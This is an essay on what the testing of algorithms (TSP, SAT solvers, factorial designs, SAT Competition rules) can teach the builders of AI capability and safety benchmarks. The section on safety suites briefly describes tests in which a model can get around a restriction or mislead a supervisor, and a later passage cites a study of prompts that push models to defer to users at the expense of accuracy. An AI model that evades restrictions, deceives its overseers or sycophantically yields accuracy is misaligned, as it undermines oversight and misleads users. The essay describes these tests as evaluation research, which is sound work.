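# Choosing test instances and reporting results: what experimental algorithmics offers AI capability and safety benchmarks

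## How algorithms and AI models are tested

Experimental algorithmics is the study of algorithms by running them in designed experiments, alongside the mathematical analysis computer scientists have traditionally relied on. It became a field of its own in the 1990s, and researchers spent much of that decade arguing about which test problems to use, what to measure and what a paper has to report. People who test AI models now face the same choices. They give a model a collection of questions or tasks, called a benchmark, score its answers and publish the score. Developers, customers and governments then treat that score as a sign of what the model can do or how safely it behaves.

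### Two problems and some vocabulary

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem. A problem is a general question with some details left blank, and an instance of the problem fills them in. The travelling salesman problem (TSP), for example, is to find the shortest round trip through a given set of cities. A list of 22 cities, with the distances between them, is one instance. A test suite, or "testbed" in the older literature, is a named collection of instances with a rule for scoring them. TSP researchers have shared one called TSPLIB since 1991.

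The most obvious algorithm for the TSP lists every possible tour and keeps the shortest. For 22 cities there are about $2.6 \times 10^{19}$ tours, and a computer that checked a billion of them a second would need about 800 years. William Cook and three colleagues quote a similar estimate from the Washington Post (1,000 years on a laptop for 22 cities) in the University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea*, where they present the shortest walking route through all 81,998 stops, which would take 178 days to walk.

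They needed two kinds of program. The first was a heuristic, which finds good answers quickly but cannot guarantee the best one. A very simple heuristic for the TSP always goes to the nearest unvisited city. Keld Helsgaun's LKH program is far more refined. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* recounts that LKH took less than an hour to find a tour less than 0.1% longer than the shortest, and that a day later Helsgaun had found the shortest tour, though nobody could yet be sure it was the shortest.

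Proving that no shorter tour existed required an exact program, Concorde. It works on a looser version of the problem, in which a tour may use half of one road and half of another. Every real tour is also allowed in the looser version, so the length of its best solution is a lower bound on the length of any real tour. Concorde raises this bound by adding rules that all real tours obey. When that stalls, it splits the remaining tours into two groups, such as those that use a certain road and those that don't, and works on each group separately. The proof is complete when the lower bound equals the length of the best tour found. For the Korean bars, this took three months and roughly 44 years of processor time.

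The other running example is satisfiability, or SAT. An instance is a logical formula such as

(*a* or *b* or not *c*) and (not *a* or *c* or *d*) and (not *b* or not *c* or not *d*)

in which each bracket is a clause and each letter is a variable that can be true or false. The question is whether some choice of values makes every clause true at once. Here the answer is yes: make *a* and *c* true and *b* false, and *d* no longer matters. Engineers translate many practical questions into this form, for example whether a chip design can ever reach a forbidden state. With $n$ variables there are $2^n$ combinations to try. At one per microsecond, 50 variables would take about 36 years.

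Some answers to these problems are much easier to check than others. Anyone can plug in the values above and see that the formula holds, or add up the length of a tour. Showing that no values work, or that no shorter tour exists, requires a proof, which may be very long.

### Why theory does not predict performance

Theorists usually judge an algorithm by how its number of steps grows with the size of the instance, taking the worst case at each size and ignoring constant factors. The guarantee holds for every input and every computer, and for large inputs the growth rate can matter more than the code or the hardware. McGeoch, in *A Guide to Experimental Algorithmics*, describes a race that the programmer Jon Bentley staged between two solutions to the same problem. One took time proportional to $n^3$ and ran as carefully tuned code on a fast workstation. The other took time proportional to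 $n$ and ran in interpreted Basic on a 2 MHz home computer. The home computer was faster once $n$ passed 5,800.

But the worst case may be rare. In *Towards a Discipline of Experimental Algorithmics*, Moret gives the classic example of the simplex method for linear programming, the technique behind Concorde's floor. Its running time is exponential in the worst case, but in practice it typically grows only as a low power of the input size. McGeoch (2007) reports in *Experimental Algorithmics* that Quicksort, a standard way to sort a list, can run thousands of times faster on a million numbers than its worst-case bound suggests.

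No known algorithm for SAT or the TSP is fast on every instance, and most experts doubt that one exists. But Nordström (2015), in *On the Interplay Between Proof Complexity and SAT Solving*, reports that SAT solvers handle real-world formulas with millions of variables, often in close to linear time. The same solvers fail on some specially built formulas with a few hundred variables, so size alone is a poor predictor of how hard an instance is.

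Large constant factors can also make an algorithm impractical. Moret mentions an algorithm for a network problem whose running time grows only as the cube of the input size, but with a constant factor of around $10^{150}$.

A more recent case concerns SAT. The exponential time hypothesis was that any algorithm for 3-SAT, the version with three variables per clause, needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some fixed $c$ above zero. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted it with an algorithm whose running time Lance Fortnow gives in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) as roughly $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains a second refutation. The result is a major theorem, but it makes no practical difference to users of SAT solvers. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's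 parameters that the version attaining the stated bound stops simply trying every combination only on inputs with at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which no computer could store. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the search method used in today's solvers. For the TSP, the result makes no difference even in theory.

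So anyone who wants to know how a solver will do on chip designs has to run it on chip designs, or on something like them. Such a test runs a particular program on a particular machine, and an algorithm's published description usually leaves out details that affect speed. Johnson (2001), in *A Theoretician's Guide to the Experimental Analysis of Algorithms*, points out that an experiment therefore gives direct information only about the implementation. A handful of instances may also mislead. When Cook's team changed its search strategy for the Korean tour, it needed to examine only 2,121 subproblems, compared with 113,651 to 830,505 for its four previous large instances. The team says it lacks the computing resources to run enough trials to find out whether the new strategy was better or happened to suit this map.

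### How experimental algorithmics arose

Early computer scientists such as Donald Knuth implemented the algorithms they designed. But many experiments at the time were sloppy, and Johnson says this led to the turn towards mathematical analysis in the 1960s. Analysis then dominated for about thirty years. Moret complains that by the end of this period, theorists were publishing algorithms that nobody had programmed, built on other algorithms that nobody had programmed either.

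Experiments came back gradually. Bentley began a widely read magazine column on practical programming in 1983. *Benchmarking in Optimization* (Bartz-Beielstein, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) singles out Catherine McGeoch's 1986 work as a milestone. In 1990 David Johnson, then at AT&T Bell Laboratories, created the DIMACS Implementation Challenges, named after a research centre for discrete mathematics and theoretical computer science at Rutgers University. According to *tribute to DSJ*, a set of slides about his career, he did so because he found worst-case analysis too pessimistic and the available probabilistic models too unrealistic.

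Each DIMACS challenge covers a small set of problems. Research groups around the world agree on an input format, run their programs on common instances for about a year and usually meet at a workshop to compare results. There are no real prizes, and DIMACS's *Implementation Challenges* emphasizes collaboration. The first challenge (1990–1991) covered network flows and matching, and the second (1992–1993) covered SAT and two graph problems. The eighth, which began in 2000, collected results for more than 150 TSP implementations. The thirteenth, which runs from 2026 to 2027, is again on network flows.

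As researchers ran more experiments, they argued more about how to do them. John Hooker, an operations researcher, objected in the mid-1990s that races between programs show which one is faster but not why. McGeoch distinguishes field experiments, which time a program on real inputs, from laboratory experiments, in which the researcher controls the inputs to try to learn something general. She classes the new field of experimental algorithmics as laboratory work. Moret wanted experiments to supplement worst-case analysis, which he thought had served researchers well.

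Johnson's guide came out of more than a decade of running, surveying and refereeing experiments. He organised it around ten principles, which in plain words are:

1. Run experiments whose results will be news to somebody.
2. Connect the work to what others have published.
3. Use test instances that can support general conclusions.
4. Design experiments that get the most out of the computing time.
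5. Use reasonably efficient code.
6. Make sure that others can reproduce the results.
7. Make sure that others can compare their results with these.
8. Report the full story.
9. Draw conclusions that the data justify, and look for explanations.
10. Present the data in a way that informs the reader.

### How an AI benchmark works

An AI benchmark starts from a set of instances, which AI researchers usually call items or tasks. An item may be a multiple-choice question, a mathematics problem or a piece of office work that would take a person all day. The harness is the software that presents each item to the model, gives the model any tools it may use and enforces limits on time or length. A grader, which can be an answer key, a test program, a person or another AI model, determines whether the result is right. The score is usually the share of items for which the grader accepts the result,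 and a leaderboard ranks models by score.

In an invented but typical example of a coding task, users of a public software library for calendar dates reported that adding one year to 29 February crashes the program. The library's maintainers fixed the bug and wrote tests for the fix. To make this a benchmark item, the benchmark's developers restore the code to its state just before the fix, use the bug report as the question and hide the maintainers' tests.

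The harness copies the old code into an isolated environment and sends the model a prompt containing the bug report, instructions and a list of available tools, which might include commands to open a file, edit a file and run a program. The model outputs a command, and the harness runs it and sends back whatever the computer printed. This may repeat dozens of times as the model searches for the faulty function, reproduces the crash, changes a few lines and tries the program again. The run ends when the model signals that it has finished or reaches a limit, such as a maximum number of tokens (the short chunks of text that models read and write, and that providers charge for).

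The grader then applies the model's changes to a fresh copy of the code and runs the hidden tests. Some of these tests failed before the changes and should now pass. The rest passed before and should still pass, which guards against changes that break something else. If every test passes, the item counts as solved. A model that solves 410 of 500 items scores 82%.

The score can depend on more than the model's ability. For example, a bug report might not say whether a year after 29 February means 28 February or 1 March. Either is reasonable, but if the hidden tests expect 1 March, a model that chose 28 February fails the item. Answer keys can also be wrong. A model that fails an item may pass it with a different harness that has better tools or a higher limit. It may also pass on a second attempt, because models normally choose their words partly at random.

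### Capability suites and safety suites

The coding task belongs to a capability suite, which tests whether a model can do something when it tries. Safety suites mostly test what a model does when it has several options. One common kind sends harmful requests, such as for help with fraud, and counts how often the model complies. Its designers may add harmless requests that look similar, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score. Another kind gives the model a job in a simulated company, where the quickest way to finish is to get around a restriction or mislead a supervisor, and the grader reviews the record of what the model did.

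Tests of dangerous capabilities fall between capability and safety benchmarks. They measure whether a model can, for example, break into a computer network, and they work like other capability tests except that a high score is a cause for concern.

Capability and safety suites also need different kinds of grading. Hidden tests can determine whether a bug has been fixed, but deciding whether a reply was misleading or gave a fraudster real help requires judgement, often from another model.

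### What corresponds to what

| Testing algorithms | Testing AI models | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Program that implements an algorithm | Model together with its harness | Programmers can read what a program does at each step. Nobody can yet read a model that way. |
| Problem, such as the TSP | Ability, such as coding or honesty | A definition settles what counts as a TSP instance. No definition settles what counts as a coding task. |
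| Instance | Item | An instance is mathematically exact. An item is often in ordinary language, can be ambiguous, and may have been in the model's training data. |
| Running time, or a count of steps | Tokens, or cost in money | Providers set prices and can change them, and extra tokens often buy a better answer. |
| Optimal value | Answer key or other grader | A proof can establish that a tour is the shortest. An answer key usually rests on somebody's judgement. |

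## The view that tests should explain, not rank

Hooker (1995), in *Testing Heuristics*, compared most experiments on algorithms to track meets. A researcher has an idea for a new algorithm, turns it into a program and runs it against established programs on a standard set of instances. The researcher writes a paper only if the new program wins. Hooker called this competitive testing. He thought it suited product development but was a poor way to do research.

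Authors who want to win put every clever device they can think of into their programs. Two entrants then differ in many ways, and no one can tell from a race between them which difference mattered. Hooker imagined structural engineers who learned their trade only by holding contests between finished bridges. They could hold only a few a year and would struggle to learn much from any of them. He wrote that programmers do find out why their programs are fast, but mostly from informal trial runs early in the design, which they don't publish.

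Races also reward tuning. Most algorithms have adjustable settings, and an author can pick the ones that work best on the instances in the race. Nobody can say how much of this is fair, or how much the author should tune the rival program. Established programs may have decades of work behind them, so a good new idea can lose to them and be abandoned. Hooker cites a suggestion that researchers might have dismissed interior point methods, then a new approach to linear programming, as too unpromising to pursue if the methods had appeared a couple of years later, when programs based on the simplex method had improved.

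### How instances and methods narrow together

Hooker thought that races also distort the choice of instances, without anybody cheating. His argument goes like this:

1. New instances usually first appear in a paper that presents a new algorithm.
2. The paper would probably not exist if the algorithm had done badly on them. So the instances that enter the literature are mostly ones that some existing algorithm handles well.
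3. Other researchers adopt these instances as the standard test.
4. A later algorithm with different strengths does poorly on the standard test. Its author gives up on it, or can't get it published.
5. The algorithms that survive are good at the same things as the earlier ones, and the next round of papers starts from there.

Suppose the first good heuristics for the travelling salesman problem happened to suit maps with evenly spread cities. Those maps would become the standard tests, and a heuristic that was excellent on clustered cities would look like a failure.

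Hooker gave no measurements of this effect, so it is plausible, but its size is unknown. The selection he described makes algorithms look better, but people who build AI benchmarks often look for questions that models get wrong, which makes models look worse than they would on typical questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses questions that people find easy and that it is surprising to see a leading model fail. As Hooker argued for algorithms, a training method that does not improve results on the popular benchmarks will have trouble finding supporters.

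### Factorial designs

Hooker's alternative was the controlled experiment. The researcher starts with a guess about what makes instances hard, then generates instances that differ in that respect and are otherwise alike. Hooker expected these instances to be deliberately untypical of real problems, since the aim is to isolate the effect of one characteristic.

A factorial design does this for several characteristics, called factors, at once. Each factor gets a few levels, and the researcher tests every combination. The invented example below uses one SAT solver and two factors, size and structure. Each cell shows the average number of search steps over 50 instances.

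| | No structure | Variables in loosely linked clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 100 variables | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 200 variables | 40,000 | 3,000 |

Doubling the size multiplies the work by 20 when there is no structure, but only by 3 when the variables form clusters. Statisticians call this an interaction, which means that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another.

Suppose a benchmark library contains only small unstructured puzzles and large clustered formulas from industry, and the solver averages 2,000 steps on the small instances and 3,000 on the large ones. A researcher with only this library would conclude that size hardly matters, which is wrong for both kinds of instance. Drawing formulas at random wouldn't help, as Hooker pointed out, because some structures common in practice almost never arise by chance.

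However, these experiments grow quickly. *Experimental Evaluation of Heuristic Optimization Algorithms* (Rardin and Uzsoy, 2001) gives an example from network design. Eight features of the network at two levels each give 256 combinations, and three instances of each, in case one is atypical, make 768. Three algorithm settings at two levels each give eight versions of the algorithm. Because the algorithm makes random choices, each version needs about five runs per instance, which brings the total to 30,720 runs. Rardin and Uzsoy recommend running small pilot studies to find out which factors can be dropped, and giving every version the same instances so that none gets an easier set by luck.

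No experimental design can determine which factors to include. Hooker conceded that choosing them takes insight and trial and error, but he thought algorithm researchers ought to struggle with that problem.

### Why a branching rule works

Hooker's main example was his own study with Vinay, *Branching Rules for Satisfiability* (1995). Many SAT solvers of the time worked by branching. The solver picks a variable, gives it a value, simplifies the formula and continues. If it reaches a contradiction, it backs up and tries the other value. The rule for picking the variable can change the amount of searching by several orders of magnitude. Hooker and Vinay wanted to know why one successful rule, the Jeroslow–Wang rule, worked so well.

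The rule scores every literal, meaning a variable or its negation. The score of a literal $L$ is

$$J(L) = \sum_{\text{clauses containing } L} 2^{-n},$$

where $n$ is the number of literals in the clause. The solver makes the highest-scoring literal true first, which favours literals that occur in many short clauses. Take the formula from the previous section:

(*a* or *b* or not *c*) and (not *a* or *c* or *d*) and (not *b* or not *c* or not *d*)

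"Not *c*" occurs in two clauses of three literals, so it scores 2 × 1/8 = 1/4. Every other literal scores 1/8. The solver therefore starts by making *c* false.

Hooker and Vinay considered two explanations. The first, the satisfaction hypothesis, is that a good rule moves towards the part of the search most likely to contain a solution. This was the rule's original motivation. Random values make a clause with $n$ literals false with probability $2^{-n}$, so short clauses are the least likely to be satisfied by chance, and it makes sense to deal with them first.

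According to the simplification hypothesis, a good rule leaves the simplest formulas, with fewer and shorter clauses. Nearly every branch in a long search is a dead end, so search time depends on how quickly the solver can establish this, and simpler formulas make it quicker.

The satisfaction hypothesis leads to two predictions. The first is that a rule based on $J(L) - J(\text{not } L)$ should beat Jeroslow–Wang. Making $L$ true satisfies the clauses that contain $L$ but shortens those that contain "not $L$", which makes them harder to satisfy, so the difference is a more accurate guide to the chance of a solution. The second is that a reversed rule, which picks the same variable as Jeroslow–Wang but tries the opposite value first, should do badly.

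To test this, Hooker and Vinay wrote a plain solver and changed nothing but the branching rule. They ran nine rules on 152 instances of 11 types from the DIMACS library, with a limit of two hours per run. These are the average times for one type, formulas with 100 variables:

| Branching rule | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 4,787 |
| Jeroslow–Wang | 461 |
| More accurate estimate, $J(L) - J(\text{not } L)$ | 4,378 |
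| Reversed Jeroslow–Wang | 414 |
| Two-sided, $J(x) + J(\text{not } x)$ | 183 |

Both predictions failed. The more accurate estimate was worse than Jeroslow–Wang on 9 of the 11 types and never significantly better. The reversed rule did about as well as the original on 8 types.

The simplification hypothesis explains why the reversed rule did well. If both values of a variable lead to dead ends, the solver has to try both, so the order makes no difference. The hypothesis also suggests choosing variables by the sum of their two scores, since the solver will probably have to explore both sides. This two-sided rule beat Jeroslow–Wang on 10 of the 11 types, and the difference was significant on five.

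The refutation is stronger than the confirmation. Hooker and Vinay's mathematical model of simplification pointed to the rule $J(\text{not } L) - J(L)$, the exact opposite of the one that had failed. They had reason to expect this rule to work badly too, and dropped one of its terms before testing. The study also controlled only the program, not the instances, which came from a ready-made library. Hooker distrusted such collections, and he and Vinay acknowledged that this one might be biased.

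Their solver was slower than programs others had entered in the DIMACS challenge. Hooker wrote that, by the usual standard, the study contributed nothing. He thought this showed a flaw in the standard, because the extra features in the faster programs would have hidden the effect of the branching rule.

### Johnson's four kinds of paper

Johnson agreed with much of this. He distinguished four kinds of paper that can come out of implementing an algorithm:

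- An application paper describes what the algorithm achieved in a particular use.
- A horse race paper gives results on standard instances to show that the algorithm beats its competitors.
- An experimental analysis paper tries to find out how an algorithm behaves in practice, and what its strengths and weaknesses are.
- An experimental average-case paper uses experiments to suggest conjectures about average behaviour, where the mathematics is too hard.

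Johnson held that a horse race paper can simply report that this program got these results on these instances, but an experimental analysis must offer something more general, such as how the running time grows or how it depends on the structure of the instance. He also found "A is faster than B" more interesting and more believable when the author has measurements that explain it.

But Johnson called it highly suspect when researchers compare plain versions of two algorithms, with all the standard speed-up tricks switched off, and assume that the result would be the same with them on. A trick may help one algorithm more than the other, and slow programs can't handle the large instances on which differences often appear. The objection applies to the two-sided branching rule, because Hooker and Vinay's experiment can't show whether the rule's advantage would hold in a fast solver. It matters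 less for the satisfaction hypothesis, which failed as an explanation of the plain solver's behaviour.

Hooker and Johnson also disagreed about whether journals should publish studies of algorithms that perform miserably. Hooker wanted such studies published if the reasons are instructive. Johnson thought few readers would care that an algorithm they had never heard of was bad.

Reviewers seem to have been slow to change. Fifteen years after Hooker's complaint, *The Logic of Benchmarking* (Ruml, 2010) made the same one about research on heuristic search. One reviewer had said that any publishable paper should beat the state of the art in at least one domain. Ruml replied that hardly anyone needs a faster way to solve toy puzzles, and that the point of testing on them is to understand the algorithms.

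### Changing one thing in a question

AI researchers have applied the same idea to test questions. A well-known early example is GSM-Symbolic, from 2024. According to *LPDS* (2026), it turns 100 school mathematics problems from an older benchmark into templates, with blanks for the names and numbers. Filling in the blanks produces many versions of a problem that all need the same reasoning. The developers also tried adding a single irrelevant clause, which cut some models' accuracy by up to 65%.

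Newer models do much better on these tests. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems in their original and modified forms, and its accuracy was only 1.3 percentage points lower on the modified ones. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) starts from the same 100 problems. Of the models it tested, only GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, collapsed when the researchers added distracting material.

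*Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka, 2026) presents WhatCounts, a more tightly controlled successor. A model can fail a mathematics problem through an error in reading, reasoning or arithmetic, whereas WhatCounts only requires it to count the items in a list. The lists have no duplicates or distractors, and only the kind of item varies: addresses, chemicals, cities, people's names, phone numbers or emojis. A program that counts would do equally well on all six.

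Each of the four models scored higher on some kinds of item than on others. The gap between the best and worst kind was 41 percentage points for OpenAI's o3, 24 for Claude Sonnet 4, 14 for DeepSeek-V3 and 6 for Kimi K2. Some gap would appear by chance, since it is the difference between the highest and lowest of six scores. The reported gaps are all multiples of 1/80, which suggests 80 lists for each kind of item. In that case, a model that was right half the time on every kind would typically show a gap of about 14 points. The gaps for o3 and Claude are clearly larger than that, but those for DeepSeek and Kimi are not.

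Ríos-García and colleagues then went through possible explanations, much as Hooker and Vinay had:

- Chemical names might be harder because they take up more tokens. But when the lists had equal numbers of tokens, all four models showed gaps above 25 points.
- The models might not notice where one item ends and the next begins. But telling them which symbol separated the items made almost no difference for o3 or Claude.
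- The models might fail to recognise some items. But putting a tag around each item left the gap at 41 points for o3 and 25 for Claude.

This leaves something about the meaning or familiarity of the items, though the experiments don't show what.

All four models date from 2025 or earlier, but later ones are also sensitive to small changes. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), keyboard typos lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.4's thinking mode by 14.7 points on average. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) includes a competition problem on which GPT-5.2 dropped from 100% to 60% after a rewording that kept the meaning. The organisers chose that problem as an illustration, so the drop may not be typical.

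Humanity's First Exam also uses variations, but to measure how consistent a model is. Its 544 questions form families of four. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to get a whole family right. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, the members of a family may differ in wording, objects or layout. A failure therefore doesn't show which of these changes caused it.

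### Which design choice helped?

Forecasting researchers have made a complaint much like Hooker's about entrants that differ in many ways at once. In *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Moretti, Marisca and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers can't tell from their field's benchmarks which part of a new model made it better. Researchers publish a new neural network for predicting, say, electricity use, and credit its accuracy to a new component. But the network may also use different inputs from the networks it is compared with, or share its parameters differently among the customers whose use it predicts.

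To see how much this matters, they took existing models and changed one choice at a time. One choice is whether a model uses the same parameters for every customer (global) or also has some that are specific to each customer (hybrid). These are the errors of two models on the electricity data, where lower is better:

| | Global | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Crossformer | 0.146 | 0.141 |
| iTransformer | 0.154 | 0.139 |

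Crossformer is a hybrid model by design and iTransformer a global one. Compared as designed, Crossformer is well ahead, at 0.141 against 0.154. iTransformer is slightly ahead when both are hybrid, but Crossformer is ahead again when both are global. This is an interaction like the one in the SAT example, and a leaderboard with one row per model can't show it.

Moretti and colleagues also removed the component that lets iTransformer relate different customers or sensors to each other, and put a simple layer in its place. The error stayed about the same on three of four datasets and fell from 0.208 to 0.194 on the fourth. They accept that better data and fairer tuning would help, but argue that neither would solve this problem. Like Hooker, they recommend testing a new component with everything else held fixed.

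### What outsiders can learn about a closed model

Moretti and colleagues could do this because the code of the forecasting models is public. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't release the parameters or training data of their leading models, so outsiders can only send questions and read the answers. Hooker considered a similar case, in which a researcher compares a new algorithm with a commercial package whose features the vendor keeps secret. He called the scientific value of such comparisons "practically nil".

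That may not matter to someone who only wants to choose a model. Hooker accepted benchmarks for finished products, and a customer can use the better model without knowing why it is better. But a leaderboard of closed models does very little to show which methods of building them work.

Controlled questions avoid part of the problem, because they vary the question and keep the model the same. If o3 miscounts one kind of item far more often than another in otherwise identical lists, then the kind of item affects o3's accuracy, and we can conclude this without knowing how o3 works internally. Outsiders can also vary several things at once. *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (2026) uses a full factorial design with 32 combinations of prompt features, such as a commanding tone or personal insults, on a fixed set of tasks. The aim is to find out which kinds of pressure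 make a model defer to the user at the expense of accuracy.

But the results are harder to interpret than those of an experiment on SAT formulas. A generator can add variables to a formula while keeping its other measured properties the same. Replacing cities with chemicals changes the meaning, the spelling, the number of tokens and how often the words appeared in the training data. Researchers have to rule out each of these as the cause of a result, and sometimes they can't. Ríos-García and colleagues wanted to scramble the tokens within each item, but couldn't for Claude because they had no access to the program that splits its text into tokens.

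An explanation of how one model fails may also not hold for its next version. When Ríos-García and colleagues compared models that had received extra training on different data unrelated to counting, the kinds of item that were difficult changed unpredictably. Hooker's branching rules, by contrast, were the same in every solver that used them.

Users can change settings on some closed models, which gives limited evidence about how the models work. Raising o3's reasoning effort widened its accuracy gap between kinds of item but hardly changed its overall accuracy. Typos reduced GPT-5.4's accuracy more in thinking mode than in standard mode. Both results are surprising if extra reasoning is supposed to make models more careful, but only the developer knows what else these settings change, so something other than the reasoning may explain them.

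Outsiders can also experiment on the system around a model. *Legal RAG Bench* (2026) tests systems that search a collection of legal documents and then have a language model answer from what they found. It pairs every search model with every language model. The choice of search model had a significant effect on all three measures. The choices of search model and language model interacted on only one measure, how well the answers were grounded in the documents. These results show which component is worth replacing, even if outsiders can't explain why one language model is better than another.

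Only people who can train models can run experiments on a model's ingredients. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) tests five published improvements on small language models. Testing every combination would have required 32 models, so the researchers chose a balanced set of 16 and trained each twice. Most of the largest gains added up when the improvements were combined. Because the researchers ran only half the combinations, they can't tell some effects apart. The bigger uncertainty is whether the results hold for the largest models, which are far too expensive to train 32 times.

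## The view that shared contests work

Hooker himself granted that the DIMACS challenges had done good. Other researchers credit common test suites and open competition with much of the progress in their fields. They argue that shared tests make claims comparable, speed up research, and keep rankings reliable even when the scores themselves are misleading.

### The case for a shared target

In *Data Science at the Singularity*, the statistician David Donoho (2023) attributes the rapid progress of AI mainly to the way its researchers work together. They share data, share code that others can rerun exactly, and compete on challenge problems, each with a public dataset, a numerical score and a public leaderboard. In a field with all three habits, a researcher can rerun another team's experiment within minutes of hearing about it, change something and see if the score improves.

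Donoho thinks progress is notably slower where shared data, shared code or a common score is missing. Many scientists share data and code but have no common score. Teams in the Netflix contest had common data and a common score, but mostly didn't share their code. In some medical research the patient data are private, so outsiders can't repeat the work.

Donoho's best evidence is that challenges had already brought computers from poor to human-level performance on faces, fingerprints and voices, using techniques older than deep learning. He suggests that another technique might have had similar success if deep learning had not taken off in 2012. Nobody can check that, and the billions that companies spent on researchers and computing could explain deep learning's success instead. The leading AI companies now keep their data and code secret, yet their models have kept improving quickly. That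 counts against his account, unless sharing within each company is enough.

SAT solving shows the effect of shared code more clearly. The annual SAT Competition requires entrants to publish their source code, so a team can start from last year's best solver. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) lists three different teams at the top of the main track, all with versions of one solver, Kissat. The 2026 winner combined Kissat with a tool that exploits symmetries in formulas, according to *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), an account of the conference by the research group SAtRes. Researchers have also given language-model agents the published code and instances from the 2024 competition, and the agents used them to produce solvers that beat the human-designed winners of 2025. Good ideas clearly spread fast in this field, but three top places for one family of solvers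 also fits Hooker's warning that contests narrow the range of methods.

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist and a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, defends benchmarks in his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2026) and in an essay of the same title for the institute. He accepts most of the complaints about them, including that they narrow research, invite gaming and distort the picture of what models can do. Machine learning researchers also did not follow statisticians' advice to lock test data away and use them sparingly. They put their test data on the internet, and more than 15,000 papers used a single set of tiny pictures called CIFAR-10. In Hardt's words, benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did". His explanation is that a model's score on one dataset is a poor predictor of its score on another, but models tend to rank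 in the same order on both. He therefore regards rankings, rather than scores, as the main scientific product of benchmarks.

### How the SAT Competition works

The SAT Competition and its variants have taken place nearly every year since 2002, so the organisers have had time to deal with many of the problems that arise in contests.

Entrants supply many of the instances. SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*, the rules for 2026, requires each team in the main track to submit 20 instances that no earlier competition has used. At least 10 must be neither too easy nor too hard, meaning that MiniSat, an older solver, needs more than a minute to solve each one and the team's own solver can finish it within an hour. This brings in new instances every year, but it also lets a team submit formulas that suit its own solver.

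The organisers limit this when they pick from the submissions. Froleyks, Heule and colleagues (2021), in *SAT Competition 2020*, describe how they did it that year:

1. They received 1,260 new instances from 27 authors.
2. They removed every instance that MiniSat solved in less than ten minutes, which left 1,012.
3. From each author they drew at random up to seven instances known to be satisfiable and seven known to be unsatisfiable. If an author had too few, they filled the gap with instances whose answer nobody knew.
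4. This produced 300 instances, and they added 100 from earlier competitions.

One author submitted 393 instances and another submitted 14, and the test used 14 from each. The organisers chose the instances before running the competing solvers, so they couldn't favour anyone even by accident. In 2025 the main track again had 400 instances. Of these, 184 were new, 116 were older submissions that no competition had used, and 100 came from an anniversary collection.

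In SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, the time limit for the 2026 main track is 5,000 seconds per instance. The ranking uses PAR-2, a solver's average running time with each unsolved instance counted as twice the limit, or 10,000 seconds. Suppose solver A solves all 10 instances in 3,000 seconds each, while solver B solves eight in 100 seconds each and runs out of time on the other two. A's score is 3,000. B's is (8 × 100 + 2 × 10,000)/10 = 2,080, so B wins, although it solved fewer. If an unsolved instance counted as ten times the limit, B's score would be 10,080 and A would win. The factor of two reflects a judgement about how much users care about speed, not a mathematical fact about SAT, and it affects real results. On the satisfiable instances of the 2025 parallel track, a solver that solved 172 came third, behind two that solved 171 and 169.

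The competition penalises wrong answers much more heavily than slow ones. A solver that reports a formula as satisfiable must output values that make it true, and in the main track one that reports "unsatisfiable" must output a proof. A separate program checks the proof, and if it can't finish in time, the instance counts as unsolved. A single incorrect answer or proof disqualifies the solver. In 2020 the organisers disqualified six of 64 entries for outputting values that didn't satisfy the formula, and moved four more out of the main track for invalid proofs. *The Results of SAT Competition 2024* (Heule, Iser and colleagues, 2024) reports no wrong certificates.

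The rule is harsh because engineers rely on "unsatisfiable" as a guarantee about their designs, and one false guarantee makes all the others doubtful.

Some rules also go partway towards the controlled experiments that Hooker wanted. The SAT Competition has a "hack" track for small changes to a named solver. In 2020 an entry could differ from the original by at most 1,000 characters, though too few teams took part that year. A related contest covers SMT, which extends SAT with arithmetic and other kinds of data. Its 2026 rules (Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik, 2026, *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)*) require a team that builds on somebody else's solver to submit the original too. The new solver can win a division only if its PAR-2 score is at least 10% better than the original's. The organisers run both on the same instances, so everybody can see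 the combined effect of the additions. They also scramble each instance so that a solver can't recognise it.

### What AI leaderboards have and lack

| | SAT Competition | Typical AI leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Instances | The same for all, and mostly new each year | The same for all, but often unchanged for years |
| Who supplies them | Largely the competing teams | The benchmark's developers |
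| Who runs the test | The organisers, on identical machines | The organisers or the model's own developer, sometimes with different harnesses |
| Effort | One time limit, with a penalty for unsolved instances | Limits vary, and extra tokens often cost nothing in the score |
| Wrong answer | Disqualifies the solver | Usually counts the same as no answer |
| Grading | A program checks a solution or proof | An answer key, hidden tests, a person or another model |
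| Code | Public after the deadline | Secret for most leading models |
| Number of entries | At most four main-track solvers per author | Often unlimited, and some developers try out versions privately |

Most AI leaderboards meet the first requirement of a contest, that everybody faces the same instances and scoring rule. Their weakest points are the freshness of the instances and the choice of who runs the test.

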